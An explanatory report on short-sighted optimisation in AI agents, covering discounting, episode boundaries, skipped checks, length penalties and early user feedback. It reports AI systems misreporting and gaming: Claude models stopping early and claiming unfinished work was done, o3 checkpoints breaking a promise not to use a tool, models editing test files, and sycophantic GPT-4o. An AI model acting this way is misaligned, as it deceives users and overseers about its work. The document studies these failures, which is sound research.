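# Short-sighted optimisation in AI systems: early stopping, skipped checks and safety debt

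## What short-sighted optimisation means

Short-sighted optimisation is behaviour in which an AI system gains something now, such as a finished task or a pleased user, but causes problems that appear after the work has been scored. It matters most for agents, which are AI models that work through a task in many steps, using tools such as a file system or a browser. An agent makes many small decisions, and the person who asked for the result may see little more than the final report. Researchers disagree about what causes the behaviour, how much harm it does, and whether it is always a fault, since some have proposed building short-sighted systems on purpose.

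Suppose a company tells an agent to move its customer database to a new server and to test the backup first. The test means restoring the whole backup on a spare machine, which is slow and doesn't count towards the agent's score. The agent skips the test, copies the records and reports success. Three weeks later a disk fails, the backup turns out to be unreadable and the records are lost. The agent's run ended long before the failure, so its score doesn't change.

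### Reward, return and discounting

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system tries actions, receives a numerical score called the reward, and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. The grader is the test, model or person that produces the score. An episode is one complete attempt at a task. In the example, it runs from the company's instruction to the agent's report.

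The return is the quantity that training pushes the system to maximise. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, gives two versions of it. The simpler one adds up the rewards of an episode. The other multiplies each reward by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay:

G = r0 + γr1 + γ²r2 + γ³r3 + ...

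Sutton and Barto introduce discounting because the plain sum of rewards can grow to infinity in a task with no natural end. If rewards are bounded and the discount factor γ is below 1, the discounted sum is finite, but later rewards count for less. At γ = 0 only the first reward, r0, counts, and the textbook calls such an agent "myopic". As γ approaches 1, the agent becomes more farsighted.

A reward of 1 at every step, for ever, has a discounted total of 1/(1−γ). That number serves as the effective horizon, a rough count of the steps over which consequences still matter. It is 10 steps at γ = 0.9 and 100 steps at γ = 0.99. Rewards beyond the horizon still count, and in both cases they carry a little over a third of the total weight.

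Suppose losing the customer records is a harm of 100 and happens fifty steps after the skipped test. At γ = 0.9, the harm is weighted by 0.9 to the fiftieth power, about 0.005, so it counts as about 0.5. At γ = 0.99, the weight is about 0.605 and the harm counts as about 60.5. If skipping the test immediately saves time worth 1 point, skipping is slightly better than testing at γ = 0.9 and much worse at γ = 0.99. A gain of 1 outweighs a harm of 100 once the harm is at least 44 steps away at γ = 0.9, or 459 steps away at γ = 0.99.

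### The end of the episode

Discounting reduces the weight of later consequences, but the end of an episode removes them from the return. Sutton and Barto treat the ending as a state that the system never leaves and that yields only rewards of zero. If the episode ends with the agent's report, a disk failure three weeks later adds nothing to the return, even with no discounting (γ = 1).

For language models, the boundary is the more important of the two. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of training methods, found that nearly all frameworks set γ to 1 and that researchers rarely explore other values. In many set-ups the model receives a reward R at the end of the episode and zero at every earlier step, so with γ = 1 the return is R however long the episode runs. A γ below 1 would favour brevity by shrinking the return more for longer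 outputs. Developers who want brevity tend to leave γ alone and adjust the reward instead, for example with a length penalty, which deducts from the reward for each additional token or step.

Agent training usually follows the same pattern. In *ProCredit* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), the environment assigns a reward of 1 or 0 only after an attempt ends, which happens when the model declares completion or reaches a limit on turns. *ProCAP* (2026) does the same with a reward anywhere between 0 and 1. Both papers start from a common method, GRPO, which samples several attempts at one task, compares each attempt's reward with the group's average, and gives every turn in an attempt the same credit. If four of eight attempts at a database move pass the grader and four fail, each turn of a passing attempt gets a credit of about +1, and each turn of a failing attempt about −1. *ProCAP* describes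 this as a limitation, because harmful turns in successful attempts earn credit along with the useful ones. A false report of success in a passing attempt would be credited in this way.

Ma and colleagues also tried discounting. They trained models of three sizes in AppWorld, where agents complete tasks across several applications and automatic tests check whether each task is done. When they discounted the credit for each turn, the runs became shorter and the models solved fewer hard tasks. Undiscounted credit did better at all three sizes. At the largest size, a rival method with its default γ of 0.95, an effective horizon of 20 steps, completed 57% of the standard test tasks, while plain GRPO completed 75%. The rival method fell short even though it received extra rewards for partial progress, and Ma and colleagues attribute its shortfall to the discount factor. These are fairly small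 models in one environment, so the size of the effect may not carry over to leading systems. Its direction matches what the arithmetic would predict and gives developers a practical reason to keep γ at 1.

Language models also differ from the textbook case in how an episode ends. In classic reinforcement learning, the environment usually ends the episode because the system has reached a goal, failed or run out of steps. A language model ends it by producing a stop signal, so its learned behaviour determines the length of the episode, as Yang and colleagues point out. The database agent can therefore trigger its own grading by declaring the job complete.

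The people who design the training decide where the boundary falls. They could withhold the reward for a simulated month and then check whether the records survive. They could also keep the short episode and have the grader search the agent's log for a completed restore test, since a missing test is an early sign of the later harm. In the example, they did neither. The grader could have detected the missing test when the agent reported success, so the problem came as much from what the grader examined as from when the episode ended.

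### Three things called myopia

Writers on AI use "myopia" for a property of training, for a property of the resulting system and for a pattern of conduct.

Myopic training never reinforces an action for consequences beyond a short horizon, though how short varies. Abram Demski's 2019 attempt to define the word, *IID vs Myopia*, assigns each pair of a decision and a reward a weight for how much the decision is supposed to value the reward. Under what Demski calls absolute myopia, each decision gives weight only to its own immediate reward. Under episodic myopia, it gives weight to every reward in the same episode and none to rewards outside it. The usual training of language-model agents is myopic only in the episodic sense. Whether an episode is short depends on the task. An hour is ample for correcting a spelling mistake but far too brief for learning whether a backup works.

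Myopic cognition means that a system does not take later consequences into account, however it was trained. Short-sighted behaviour is observable action that gains something now but causes problems later. The three often occur together, but the database example can be changed so that each occurs alone.

In myopic training, a supervisor scores each step as soon as the agent takes it, and no later event affects the score. The agent still learns to run a restore test, because the supervisor knows the harm a bad backup can do and gives that step a high mark. The agent may also have learned from earlier training text to give weight to whether the records survive. In his report *Scheming AIs*, Joe Carlsmith considers developers who deliberately use short episodes to try to induce long-term optimisation. He thinks this, like training on long episodes, makes goals that extend beyond the episode more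 likely.

Myopic cognition can also occur alone, in an agent whose training had a long horizon and whose behaviour is sound. Suppose developers delay the reward until a simulated month has passed, so that lost records lower it. An agent might learn from this simply to carry out every check its instructions mention. It would then run the backup test because the instructions mention it, without regard to next month's records.

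An agent can behave short-sightedly even when it values later outcomes. Suppose the same long training produces an agent that gives great weight to next month's records. It finds a log of a successful restore, doesn't notice that the log belongs to a different server, and skips the test as redundant. The company loses its data as before, this time because the agent made a mistake.

A skipped test is therefore poor evidence of why it was skipped. It is also uncertain how training affects cognition. *Open Problems with Myopia*, a 2021 forum post, says that myopic training might produce myopic cognition but is not sufficient for it, and that it is unclear exactly what myopic cognition is. A developer can read the discount factor and the episode boundary in the training code, but has no comparable place to look up what a model gives weight to.

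### How the word entered alignment writing

Alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems act as their users intend, borrowed the word "myopic" from reinforcement learning and at first used it mostly for a property that might be useful. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) included a section on "myopic reinforcement learning", in which an agent maximises reward only in the present step. Such an agent has no incentive to carry out long-term plans or to accept a loss now for a gain later. They suggested that it might be less prone to some of the failures that worried them, because those failures can take several steps to bring reward.

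They also acknowledged drawbacks. With a myopic agent, the user has to work out which individual steps deserve credit, which limits how far the agent can improve on the user's own ideas. The user also becomes responsible for avoiding long-term harm. In the database example, the company would have to make sure that the backup test earns credit.

The word "myopia" spread through online alignment forums in 2019. A commenter under *IID vs Myopia* traced its first use on LessWrong, one of those forums, to a post by the researcher Evan Hubinger, who described a myopic agent as one that considers only how best to answer the single question in front of it. Demski did not want to treat myopia as "necessarily 'wrong'" and gave prediction as a case where it is useful. A forecasting system should make each forecast as accurate as it can, and should never spoil one forecast to make later data easier to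 predict. The word's meaning remained loose. Another reader complained of having no idea what Demski meant by it, and Demski replied that any definition, including his own, was probably too hasty.

*Open Problems with Myopia* stated the hope in its simplest form. An agent faces a button that gives a reward of +1 in the present episode and −10 in the next. An agent that refrains is giving up reward now for more later, and deception can work the same way, with a system behaving well during training in order to pursue other aims afterwards. The post therefore looks for agents that reliably press the button. Skipping the backup test closely resembles pressing the button, with a small gain now and a larger loss once the episode is over, but in that case the company wants the agent to hold back. Much of the confusion around the word arises because a researcher worried about deception would be reassured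 by a disposition that would alarm a customer worried about data.

### Four views and what divides them

One view is that training rewards early stopping and skipped checks, because a run that only looks complete to the grader can score as well as one that is complete. A related complaint is that companies collect user feedback too soon, when users still like the answer but haven't yet seen its results. Others defend a short horizon as a safeguard, because a system with no goals for the distant future has little reason to scheme to influence it. The remaining view is that agents simply misjudge when they are finished, much as the agent with the wrong log did.

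These views can all be partly right, since they concern different systems and different senses of the word, but they lead to different expectations. More capable agents should skip fewer necessary checks if misjudgement is the main cause, but if the reward is the main cause, they could instead become better at finding the omissions that a grader misses. It therefore matters how common the behaviour is and whether it fades as models improve. People also disagree about whether the effects stay separate or build up into a safety debt, the work needed to close the accumulated gaps between the safety measures a system has and those it needs, and about whether failures of this kind could ever be catastrophic. The choice of remedy depends on the answers. Later scoring and longer episodes might correct the database agent's behaviour, but they would also teach it to give weight to a more distant future,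 which defenders of a short horizon want to avoid.

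## The case that training rewards early stopping and skipped checks

The agent in the database example skipped the backup test because the test was slow and earned it no reward. Researchers who blame training for short-sighted behaviour think many agents are in the same position. A check takes the agent time during the episode, while most of the benefit comes afterwards and goes to the user. A short calculation, devised for this report with invented numbers, shows where the agent's interests and the user's diverge.

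### When skipping a check pays

The calculation needs five quantities:

- q is the chance that the work has a hidden defect, such as an unreadable backup.
- s is the chance that the check finds the defect and allows the agent to repair it.
- d is the chance that the grader notices a defect that is still there at the end.
- R is the reward for passing, which the agent loses if the grader notices a defect.
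- c is the cost of checking, in the same units as the reward.

An agent that skips the check loses the reward only if the work has a defect and the grader notices it, so on average it earns R(1 − q·d). If the agent checks, a defect survives with probability q(1 − s), and the average is R(1 − q(1 − s)·d) − c. Checking therefore scores better only if

q·s·d·R > c

The user's position is different. A surviving defect will later cause some harm, L, and the check prevents that harm with probability q·s. If the user puts the same value c on the time that checking takes, the user wants the check whenever

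q·s·L > c

The agent's condition contains d, the grader's chance of noticing, and has no place for the later harm L.

In the database example, let q = 0.2, s = 0.8, d = 0.1, R = 1, c = 0.03 and L = 50. The agent skips the test because its expected gain from testing, 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.016, is less than 0.03. The user wants the test run because the user's expected gain is 0.2 × 0.8 × 50 = 8. Making the records ten times as valuable would not change the agent's calculation. The agent benefits from testing once d exceeds 0.03/0.16 = 0.1875, so a grader that caught one unreadable backup in five, instead of one in ten, would be enough.

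Better detection doesn't always close the gap. Suppose only 3 backups in 100 are unreadable. Even if the grader catches every one, the agent still skips the test, because it would gain an expected 0.024 from the test and lose 0.03 by running it. The user wants the test whenever more than 0.075% of backups are bad. The gap remains because the agent loses at most R, which is 1, from a failed episode, while the user loses 50 from the failure.

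The same logic applies to early stopping. If the agent knows that part of the job is undone, the defect is certain and q = 1. Here s is the chance that the agent would complete the missing part if it carried on, so carrying on is worthwhile only if s·d·R > c. An easy part, with s = 0.9 and c = 0.02, is worth finishing if d is above about 0.02, while a hard part, with s = 0.3 and c = 0.15, is worth finishing only if d is above 0.5. Agents under this kind of pressure can be expected to finish the easy parts of a job and drop the hard parts whose absence is difficult to see.

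The inequality can affect an agent even if the agent never does these sums. Training gives more credit to attempts that score above the average. With the database numbers, attempts that skip the test average 0.98, while attempts that include it average 0.966. That difference is small compared with the luck in passing or failing, and it would take roughly 500 attempts of each kind to be fairly sure of it, but it can still shift the agent's habits over a long training run.

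The inequality describes which behaviour the reward favours, but training may not produce that behaviour. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) reports experiments with models first trained on simple games. In most games the familiar action, using a key, worked well, but switching to a hammer was sometimes better. When the switch made up 1 in 23 decisions in the original games, nine of ten runs with small groups of attempts learned to make it, and reinforcement learning closed 83% of the gap to the best possible policy. When the switch was too rare, reinforcement learning strengthened the existing preference for the key instead. If a model almost never tries a restore test in training, raising d above 0.1875 may change nothing, because there are too few successful tests to reinforce.

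### What makes checking costly

Much of c comes from efforts to save computing time. Reasoning models write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, and developers use length penalties to shorten them. *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* (2025) gives one formula. The model makes several attempts at a question, and each correct answer receives an adjustment of

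−w × (its length − mean length of the correct answers) / (standard deviation of those lengths)

Here w is a weight that accounts for the question's difficulty. A correct answer one standard deviation longer than average loses w, and one shorter than average gains. Incorrect answers get no adjustment.

Dividing by the standard deviation has the side effect of penalising each check more as checks become rarer. Suppose eight correct attempts are identical except that some include a check. If four include it, each of those four receives about 2w less reward than the others. If only one includes it, the gap is about 3w. The length of the check makes no difference here, because the standard deviation changes in proportion to it. Real attempts vary in length for many other reasons, which makes the standard deviation larger and the penalty for a brief check smaller than in this example.

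Other designs set a token budget. *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a survey, describes a method by Aggarwal and Welleck that puts a token target in the prompt and rewards the model for meeting it. A model with a fixed budget has to take the tokens for a check from other work. The survey also covers penalties meant to protect reasoning quality. One is more lenient on long responses, to leave room for difficult questions, and another, by Su and Cardie, varies in strength with the model's accuracy. These designs protect whatever improves the graded answer. They would protect a backup test only if skipping it led to noticeably more failures in training, which requires a high enough d.

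A hard limit on length can reduce reward more than a gradual penalty does. *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* gives a reward of −1 to any response that exceeds the maximum length, treating this as a worse failure than a wrong answer. If a correct answer earns 1, running over the limit lowers its reward by 2. A check that raises the chance of running over by 1.5 percentage points then lowers the expected reward by about 0.03, the same as in the database example, before any length penalty is counted.

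For an agent, the limit is often the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. Every command and page of output uses some of it. Some harnesses (the software around a model that gives it tools, manages its memory and decides when a run ends) can summarise the earlier text and carry on, which is called compaction. If a training harness can't do this, a run that fills the window may be cut off before the agent reports anything. An agent trained this way has an incentive to finish before the window fills.

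Some training methods penalise self-checking directly. Reasoning models often go back over their earlier steps, which researchers call reflection. *Stop Unnecessary Reflection* (2026) penalises the amount of reflection as well as the length of the reasoning, and adjusts the reflection penalty to the complexity of the problem. The paper justifies this partly on the grounds that incorrect solutions contained excessive reflection. That doesn't show that reflection caused the errors, because the paper also found more reflection on more complex problems, where models presumably make more mistakes anyway.

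*Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025) found that models trained with a length penalty came to reason at greater length than models trained without one. Without the penalty, the models' answers grew rapidly while their reasoning stayed about the same length. The paper calls this reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. With the penalty, reasoning and answers grew together at a moderate pace.

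Reinforcement learning can also push towards too much checking. *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning* (2025) describes models that judge their own steps and reject the bad ones. Its training method gives no credit to the rejected steps, because otherwise the models could come to rely too much on reflection and write needlessly long chains of reasoning.

These experiments measured the length or amount of reasoning, mostly on questions with short answers. None of them varied a length penalty or a budget and then counted how often an agent ran a check that its task needed. A restore test also differs from reasoning because it is an action that produces new information. The link from length penalties to skipped checks is therefore inferred from the incentives. That inference is reasonable when a check uses tokens and the grader can't detect its benefit, but the comparison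 with and without a penalty shows that behaviour may not match the simplest prediction from the reward.

### What graders miss

A grader that checks only the outcome will have a low d for any defect that takes time to appear. For example, a backup that nobody has tried to restore looks much the same whether or not it works. Automatic tests have this weakness even in programming, where grading is comparatively easy, because they cover only what their writers thought to test.

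Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives an example in his April 2026 essay *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*. He asked Claude Opus 4.5, a model from the company Anthropic, to convert a program to asynchronous code, which can get on with other work while it waits for something slow. The model added asynchronous versions of most of the functions, but the program kept using the old ones. The model had also planned to test its work but did no testing. In its report, it described the work as an "additive approach" that kept the old functions for compatibility. The existing tests passed because the code they covered hadn't changed, so a grader that relied on them would have passed the work.

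Tests like these are little help with work such as research or writing, where success depends partly on judgement. A human or a second AI model must assess the result, and may rely on the agent's own description of it. Greenblatt found that AI reviewers gave a reasonably accurate picture in simple cases when he told them to be critical. In harder cases, they sometimes believed false claims of success in the agent's write-up. They were also much more likely to miss cheating if nobody had told them what kind to look for.

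If the graders used in training are as easy to persuade, d depends partly on what the agent writes. The database agent could lower d by falsely stating in its report that it had tested the backup. Training would then reward both the skipped test and the false statement that hides it. The false statement is an example of overclaiming, which means reporting work that the agent's own record shows it did not do.

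### Apparent success in Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6

Greenblatt based his essay mostly on Opus 4.5 and its successor, Opus 4.6. Anthropic has since released newer models. He found that Opus 4.5 fairly consistently left parts of large, loosely specified tasks undone and then claimed to have finished. In one case, he asked it to reproduce a published paper's experiments and try some variations, and told it to be thorough, but it often skipped substantial parts of the project without mentioning this in its report. Its reports on unfinished work tended to contain long lists of what it had done, sometimes with tick marks.

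The parts the model left out were typically the harder ones, where it was more likely to make a mistake and a program couldn't easily check the result. The inequality predicts this pattern. Greenblatt tentatively guesses that training on hard-to-check tasks had rewarded models for avoiding the parts where they might visibly fail, and for not mentioning the omission.

He is less confident about another observation, that the models seemed to avoid end-to-end tests, which try out a whole system as its users would. They tended to run narrow tests that were sure to pass, and did end-to-end testing surprisingly badly even when he asked for it. He suggests that failed tests were associated with low rewards in training, so the models learned to avoid test failures.

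This would increase the agent's expected loss from checking. Suppose a check has a probability v of raising an alarm that the agent can't clear, and that the grader then fails the work. The expected loss rises from c to about c + v·R. With v = 0.02 and the other numbers unchanged, the database agent tests the backup only if d is above about 0.31, up from 0.19. Below 0.31, it expects more reward if it doesn't find out whether the backup works.

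The timing of the early stops also suggested a cause. Opus 4.5 often declared itself done just before it ran out of its 200,000-token context window. Opus 4.6 has a million-token window and tended to stop at around 500,000 to 700,000. Both models made excuses for stopping, such as time constraints that didn't exist, and they used any budget Greenblatt gave them as a reason to finish early. He thinks this behaviour is consistent with a habit from reinforcement learning, in a setting where the model could get away with stopping, and where carrying on could bring a length penalty or get it cut off at the context limit by a harness with poor compaction or none. More generally, he blames the way developers grade tasks that are hard to check.

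Greenblatt inferred the effects of training from the models' behaviour, and he says that many of his explanations are guesses. If training had punished a model for running out of room, one would expect it to stop just before its context window filled. This explains the later stops of Opus 4.6 less well, since it still had at least 300,000 tokens left, but it may have carried over a habit from shorter training runs. The imaginary deadlines also look like a habit left over from training, because nobody was deducting reward for time during Greenblatt's projects.

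His way of working probably made the problems more common, as he acknowledges. He often gave the models very difficult tasks that were hard to check, and left them running for long periods without supervision. He couldn't always tell whether a model was unwilling to finish something or unable to. When he asked Opus 4.5 whether it had completed all of its instructions, it usually said immediately that it hadn't. This suggests it already had the information, though the question may have prompted it to check its work properly for the first time.

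Greenblatt uses the term apparent-success-seeking for a model's general tendency to try to appear to have done well across many kinds of task, possibly at the expense of other objectives. He doubts that this is a single coherent aim, and doesn't think it amounts to intentional sabotage. He thinks most of the behaviour comes from a "kludge of motivations" that happened to perform well in training, together with motivated reasoning. Another Redwood Research essay, *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, also calls this misalignment "still somewhat incoherent", but adds that the behaviour increasingly resembles fitness-seeking, a family of motivations centred on performing well in training and evaluation.

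The likely effect of a better grader depends on how coherent the agent's aim is. An agent that consistently tried to look successful would run the backup test as soon as it had reason to think someone would look for it. An agent with a loose collection of habits might keep skipping the test even then, just as Greenblatt's models kept citing deadlines when they had plenty of time. Developers might have to retrain such an agent on many different tasks to remove the habit.

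Greenblatt thought it about 70% likely that within a year (by about April 2027) the behaviour would be greatly reduced, or at least no longer among the main obstacles to using the models, and about 45% likely that it would be virtually gone. The forecast covers tasks as hard for future models as his were for Opus 4.5 and 4.6. He was more confident that early stopping would improve than that overselling would. He could already suppress much of the behaviour with checklists and separate reviewers, though this slowed the work.

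He is optimistic because an agent that abandons its work halfway annoys paying customers, which gives companies a commercial reason to raise d where they can measure the result. Greenblatt expects similar behaviour to persist on tasks where even human experts often disagree about whether the work is good. He includes much of AI safety research among these tasks, and thinks stronger versions of the tendency could eventually lead to an AI takeover.

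### Learning to please the grader

Greenblatt saw the finished models but not how they changed during training. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, examined a model at several stages of training to test whether it was learning to seek reward from its grader. The researchers work at OpenAI and at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour. This is hard to test because a model that seeks reward behaves identically to one that aims to do what its developers intend whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

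They solved this by changing what a model believed about its grader and checking whether its behaviour changed too. They took two copies of the same model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In the first copy's documents, the grader preferred a compact way of writing lists in Python, while users preferred ordinary loops. In the second copy's documents, these preferences were reversed. If the first copy then used the compact style more than the second, the model was following the grader's preference over the users'. The documents described only these preferences and never showed an AI acting on them, so the model had no example to imitate.

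The two parties had to disagree because, in early trials, when the documents described only one party's preference, models tended to infer that the other parties shared it. A model might then have adopted the compact style to please its users. To test the revised method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method mostly identified which party each version was trained to please. It was least reliable for the version trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four sets of tasks.

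They then applied the method to four checkpoints, or saved stages, from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that was meant to improve its capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the later checkpoints sided with the grader more than the earlier ones. The increase was clear in some sets and small or uncertain in others. When the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and leadership, the results changed much less across checkpoints, so it is unlikely that the later ones had simply become more responsive to documents of any kind.

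The largest effect came from a test of honesty. An agent had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a file-editing tool, and then found that it needed the tool to finish its task. Some copies had read that the grader rewarded finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and others had read the opposite. An early checkpoint broke its promise in 40% of runs if it had read that the grader rewarded completion, and in 24% if it had read that the grader rewarded honesty. For a late checkpoint the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. A second test, in which the agent could falsify a report to regulators, gave a similar result.

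The late checkpoint already broke most of its promises before it read any of the documents. The rate stayed about the same when it read that the grader rewarded completion, and fell when it read that the grader rewarded honesty. In one run with the completion documents, the model wrote in its reasoning that leadership treated broken commitments as a serious failure, but that an honest refusal would fail the grader's unit tests. It then made the promise and used the tool anyway. Højmark and colleagues picked this transcript because it was striking, and other runs may be less explicit.

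They also studied two models that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks with a grader that rewarded any solution that passed the unit tests, regardless of how the model had done it. Both models learned to edit the test files instead of solving the problems. On short Python tasks, this training raised the average gap in favour of the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5. The invented documents never mentioned editing test files. This suggests that training with a grader that has a large blind spot can teach a model something broader than one trick, although Kimi K2.5 learned much less of it.

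These tests support an intermediate step in the argument, that training can make a model's behaviour depend on what it thinks the grader rewards. If the database agent had learned this, it would run the backup test when it expected a grader to look for the test and skip it otherwise, even if it had never worked on a database in training. But none of the tests described above measured early stopping or skipped checks. The evidence of a trend comes from a single training run of one model family, and mostly from short and fairly simple tasks. The checkpoints also had no safety training, so the o3 that OpenAI released may have behaved differently.

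On 4 December 2026, vigji (2026) reported in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* that the effect did not appear when the method was applied to Olmo 3, an open model whose developers have published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning. Olmo's training may not have produced the tendency, or the documents may not have changed its beliefs enough to reveal it. Højmark and colleagues had warned that a null result on a new model would be hard to interpret, because they had needed many adjustments before the method worked reliably on their own models. Vigji's result is still a reason not to assume that all reinforcement learning has this effect.

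*Physics of RL*, a forum post, hypothesises that more diverse training makes reward-seeking, or reasoning aimed at the reward itself, more likely. A habit such as tidying up a database helps in only a few environments, while working out what the grader will reward can help in nearly all of them. The post uses a simple mathematical model in which reward-seeking competes with reasoning that earns a high reward without considering it. In the model, reward-seeking can start out very rare and still come to dominate if the training is diverse enough.

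Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, published in December 2026 by Teun van der Weij and colleagues from several organisations, sets out Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for studying how training changes a model's traits. The framework quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and the researchers tested it on several training set-ups and models. They want to identify the pressures that make misaligned traits more common, so that developers can deal with the cause. They also hope that measurements will let researchers test arguments that have so far been mostly qualitative.

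Training agents on a wider range of tasks where checking matters is an obvious response to skipped checks, but it becomes more complicated if more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely, as the forum post suggests. Agents should learn to run more checks if the graders in those tasks reliably detect missing ones. But if many of the graders miss them, the wider training could also teach agents to work out which checks they can skip without losing reward.

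## The case that user feedback is collected too soon

Chatbots depend heavily on people to grade their answers. A user usually rates an answer straight after reading it, before acting on it, so the rating reflects how good the answer seems at the time. Some researchers blame this timing for much of the short-sighted behaviour of chatbots. In the skipping inequality, an early rating keeps d low, because nobody can notice a defect whose effects haven't appeared.

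### How ratings become rewards

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers and choose the one they prefer. Developers then fit a reward model, a second model that gives each answer a score, so that the scores predict people's choices. Finally, they train the chatbot to produce answers that score highly. A common assumption is that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

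P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Suppose an employee shows a chatbot the log of last night's database backup and asks whether the move to the new server can start. The chatbot could answer confidently that the backup succeeded and the move can go ahead. Or it could answer cautiously that the log shows only that the copying finished, and recommend a test restore first. The backup is unreadable, but the people rating the two answers don't know that. Suppose 70% of them prefer the confident answer because it is clear and saves an afternoon's work. The reward model would score it about 0.85 higher than the cautious one, and training would make the chatbot more likely to answer this way. If developers asked the same people a month later, after the company had lost its records, perhaps only 10% would still prefer the confident answer, and its score would be about 2.2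 lower than the cautious one's.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT, and three days later it began to withdraw it. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and hadn't fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

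OpenAI published a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May. The company trains its models on several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. For this update it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

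The checks before release relied partly on the same kind of feedback. OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users and looked at their thumbs-up ratings, preferences in side-by-side comparisons and usage. These users seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the positive signals from users. If a model has learned to win quick approval, a trial that measures quick approval will make it look better.

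The case only partly supports the argument about timing. OpenAI saw the problem within two days of the full release, so the consequences didn't take months to appear, and a test for sycophancy might have found it before launch. The company also called its diagnosis an early assessment. It said it would weigh long-term user satisfaction heavily and add sycophancy tests to its release process.

Commercial pressure may make such a change hard to sustain. *Position* (2026), a paper that calls for language models optimised for users' well-being, argues that usage-based pricing and retention goals favour quick, easy exchanges that keep people engaged. Companies rarely measure longer-term outcomes, which are hard to turn into frequent training signals.

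### Showing raters the consequences

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that early raters have to predict how things will turn out, and that they base the prediction partly on what the chatbot has just told them. The researchers consider this a worse problem than missing information. Training on these early ratings rewards answers that make people too optimistic.

The proposed remedy is reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. After a conversation, a simulated user makes a decision, and a language model acting as a "world model" simulates the result. The rater sees this result before choosing between two conversations. If the world model never reads the chatbot's answer, the chatbot can't raise its score by making the result sound better than it is.

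Liang and colleagues tested the method mainly in a simulated shop. Each customer had a requirement and a choice of three products, and had to ask the chatbot about their features. The chatbot could see the full list. The score for true usefulness was 0 if the customer bought nothing and −1 if the product missed the requirement. A suitable purchase scored up to 1, depending on how its price compared with that of the cheapest suitable product. A larger language model played the customer, the rater and the world model.

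When Llama-2-7B, a small open model, was trained on immediate ratings, satisfaction reached 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but true usefulness fell to −0.71, meaning the average customer would have been better off buying nothing. With hindsight training, satisfaction was 0.41 and usefulness was 0.18. In one example, a customer wanted a television with 8K resolution, which none of the three televisions on offer had. The chatbot trained on immediate ratings claimed that two of them did, while the one trained with hindsight answered truthfully.

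They then tested two versions of another small model, Llama-3-8B, with 200 people. Participants rated the chatbot after deciding what to buy. Those who bought something then learned whether it met their requirement, and all participants rated the chatbot again.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
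| Satisfaction after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True usefulness (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots were almost equally popular at first, even though one was much less useful. This is the strongest evidence here that an immediate rating can mislead. However, the only later event in the study was learning whether a product had a certain feature, and that information was already in the chatbot's list when it answered. A grader that compared the answers with the list could have caught the false claims without simulating anything. The result is therefore better evidence for giving raters more information than for delaying ratings by any particular amount.

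Some consequences would appear only in a much longer simulation. Liang and colleagues prove that if a rater sees only the first n steps, the error in comparing two chatbots is at most γⁿ times the largest possible difference in their total discounted rewards, where γ is the discount factor. When γ is close to 1, the rater may have to see hundreds of steps before γⁿ becomes small.

Hindsight can also fail when the harm is rare, because a comparison records which answer was better but not by how much. Suppose one backup in five is unreadable, and raters who see a good outcome still prefer the confident answer 70% of the time. That answer then wins about 58% of comparisons even with hindsight, so training still favours it. It would win fewer than half only if more than a third of backups were unreadable. To account for rare disasters properly, developers would need ratings that record how bad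 the outcome was.

### Rewarding the whole conversation

The consequences of a reply can also appear a few messages later. When a request is vague, a chatbot can guess what the user means or ask. Asking doesn't immediately answer the request, so a grader who sees only the next reply may prefer the guess, even if the user then has to correct it several times.

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, instead score each reply by where it leads. They simulate how the conversation might continue over the next few turns, with another language model playing a user who has a hidden goal, and average the scores of the resulting conversations. The score of a conversation is

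task success − min(λ × tokens, 1) + interactivity

Here λ sets the penalty for each token the user reads or writes, and an AI judge rates interactivity from 0 to 1.

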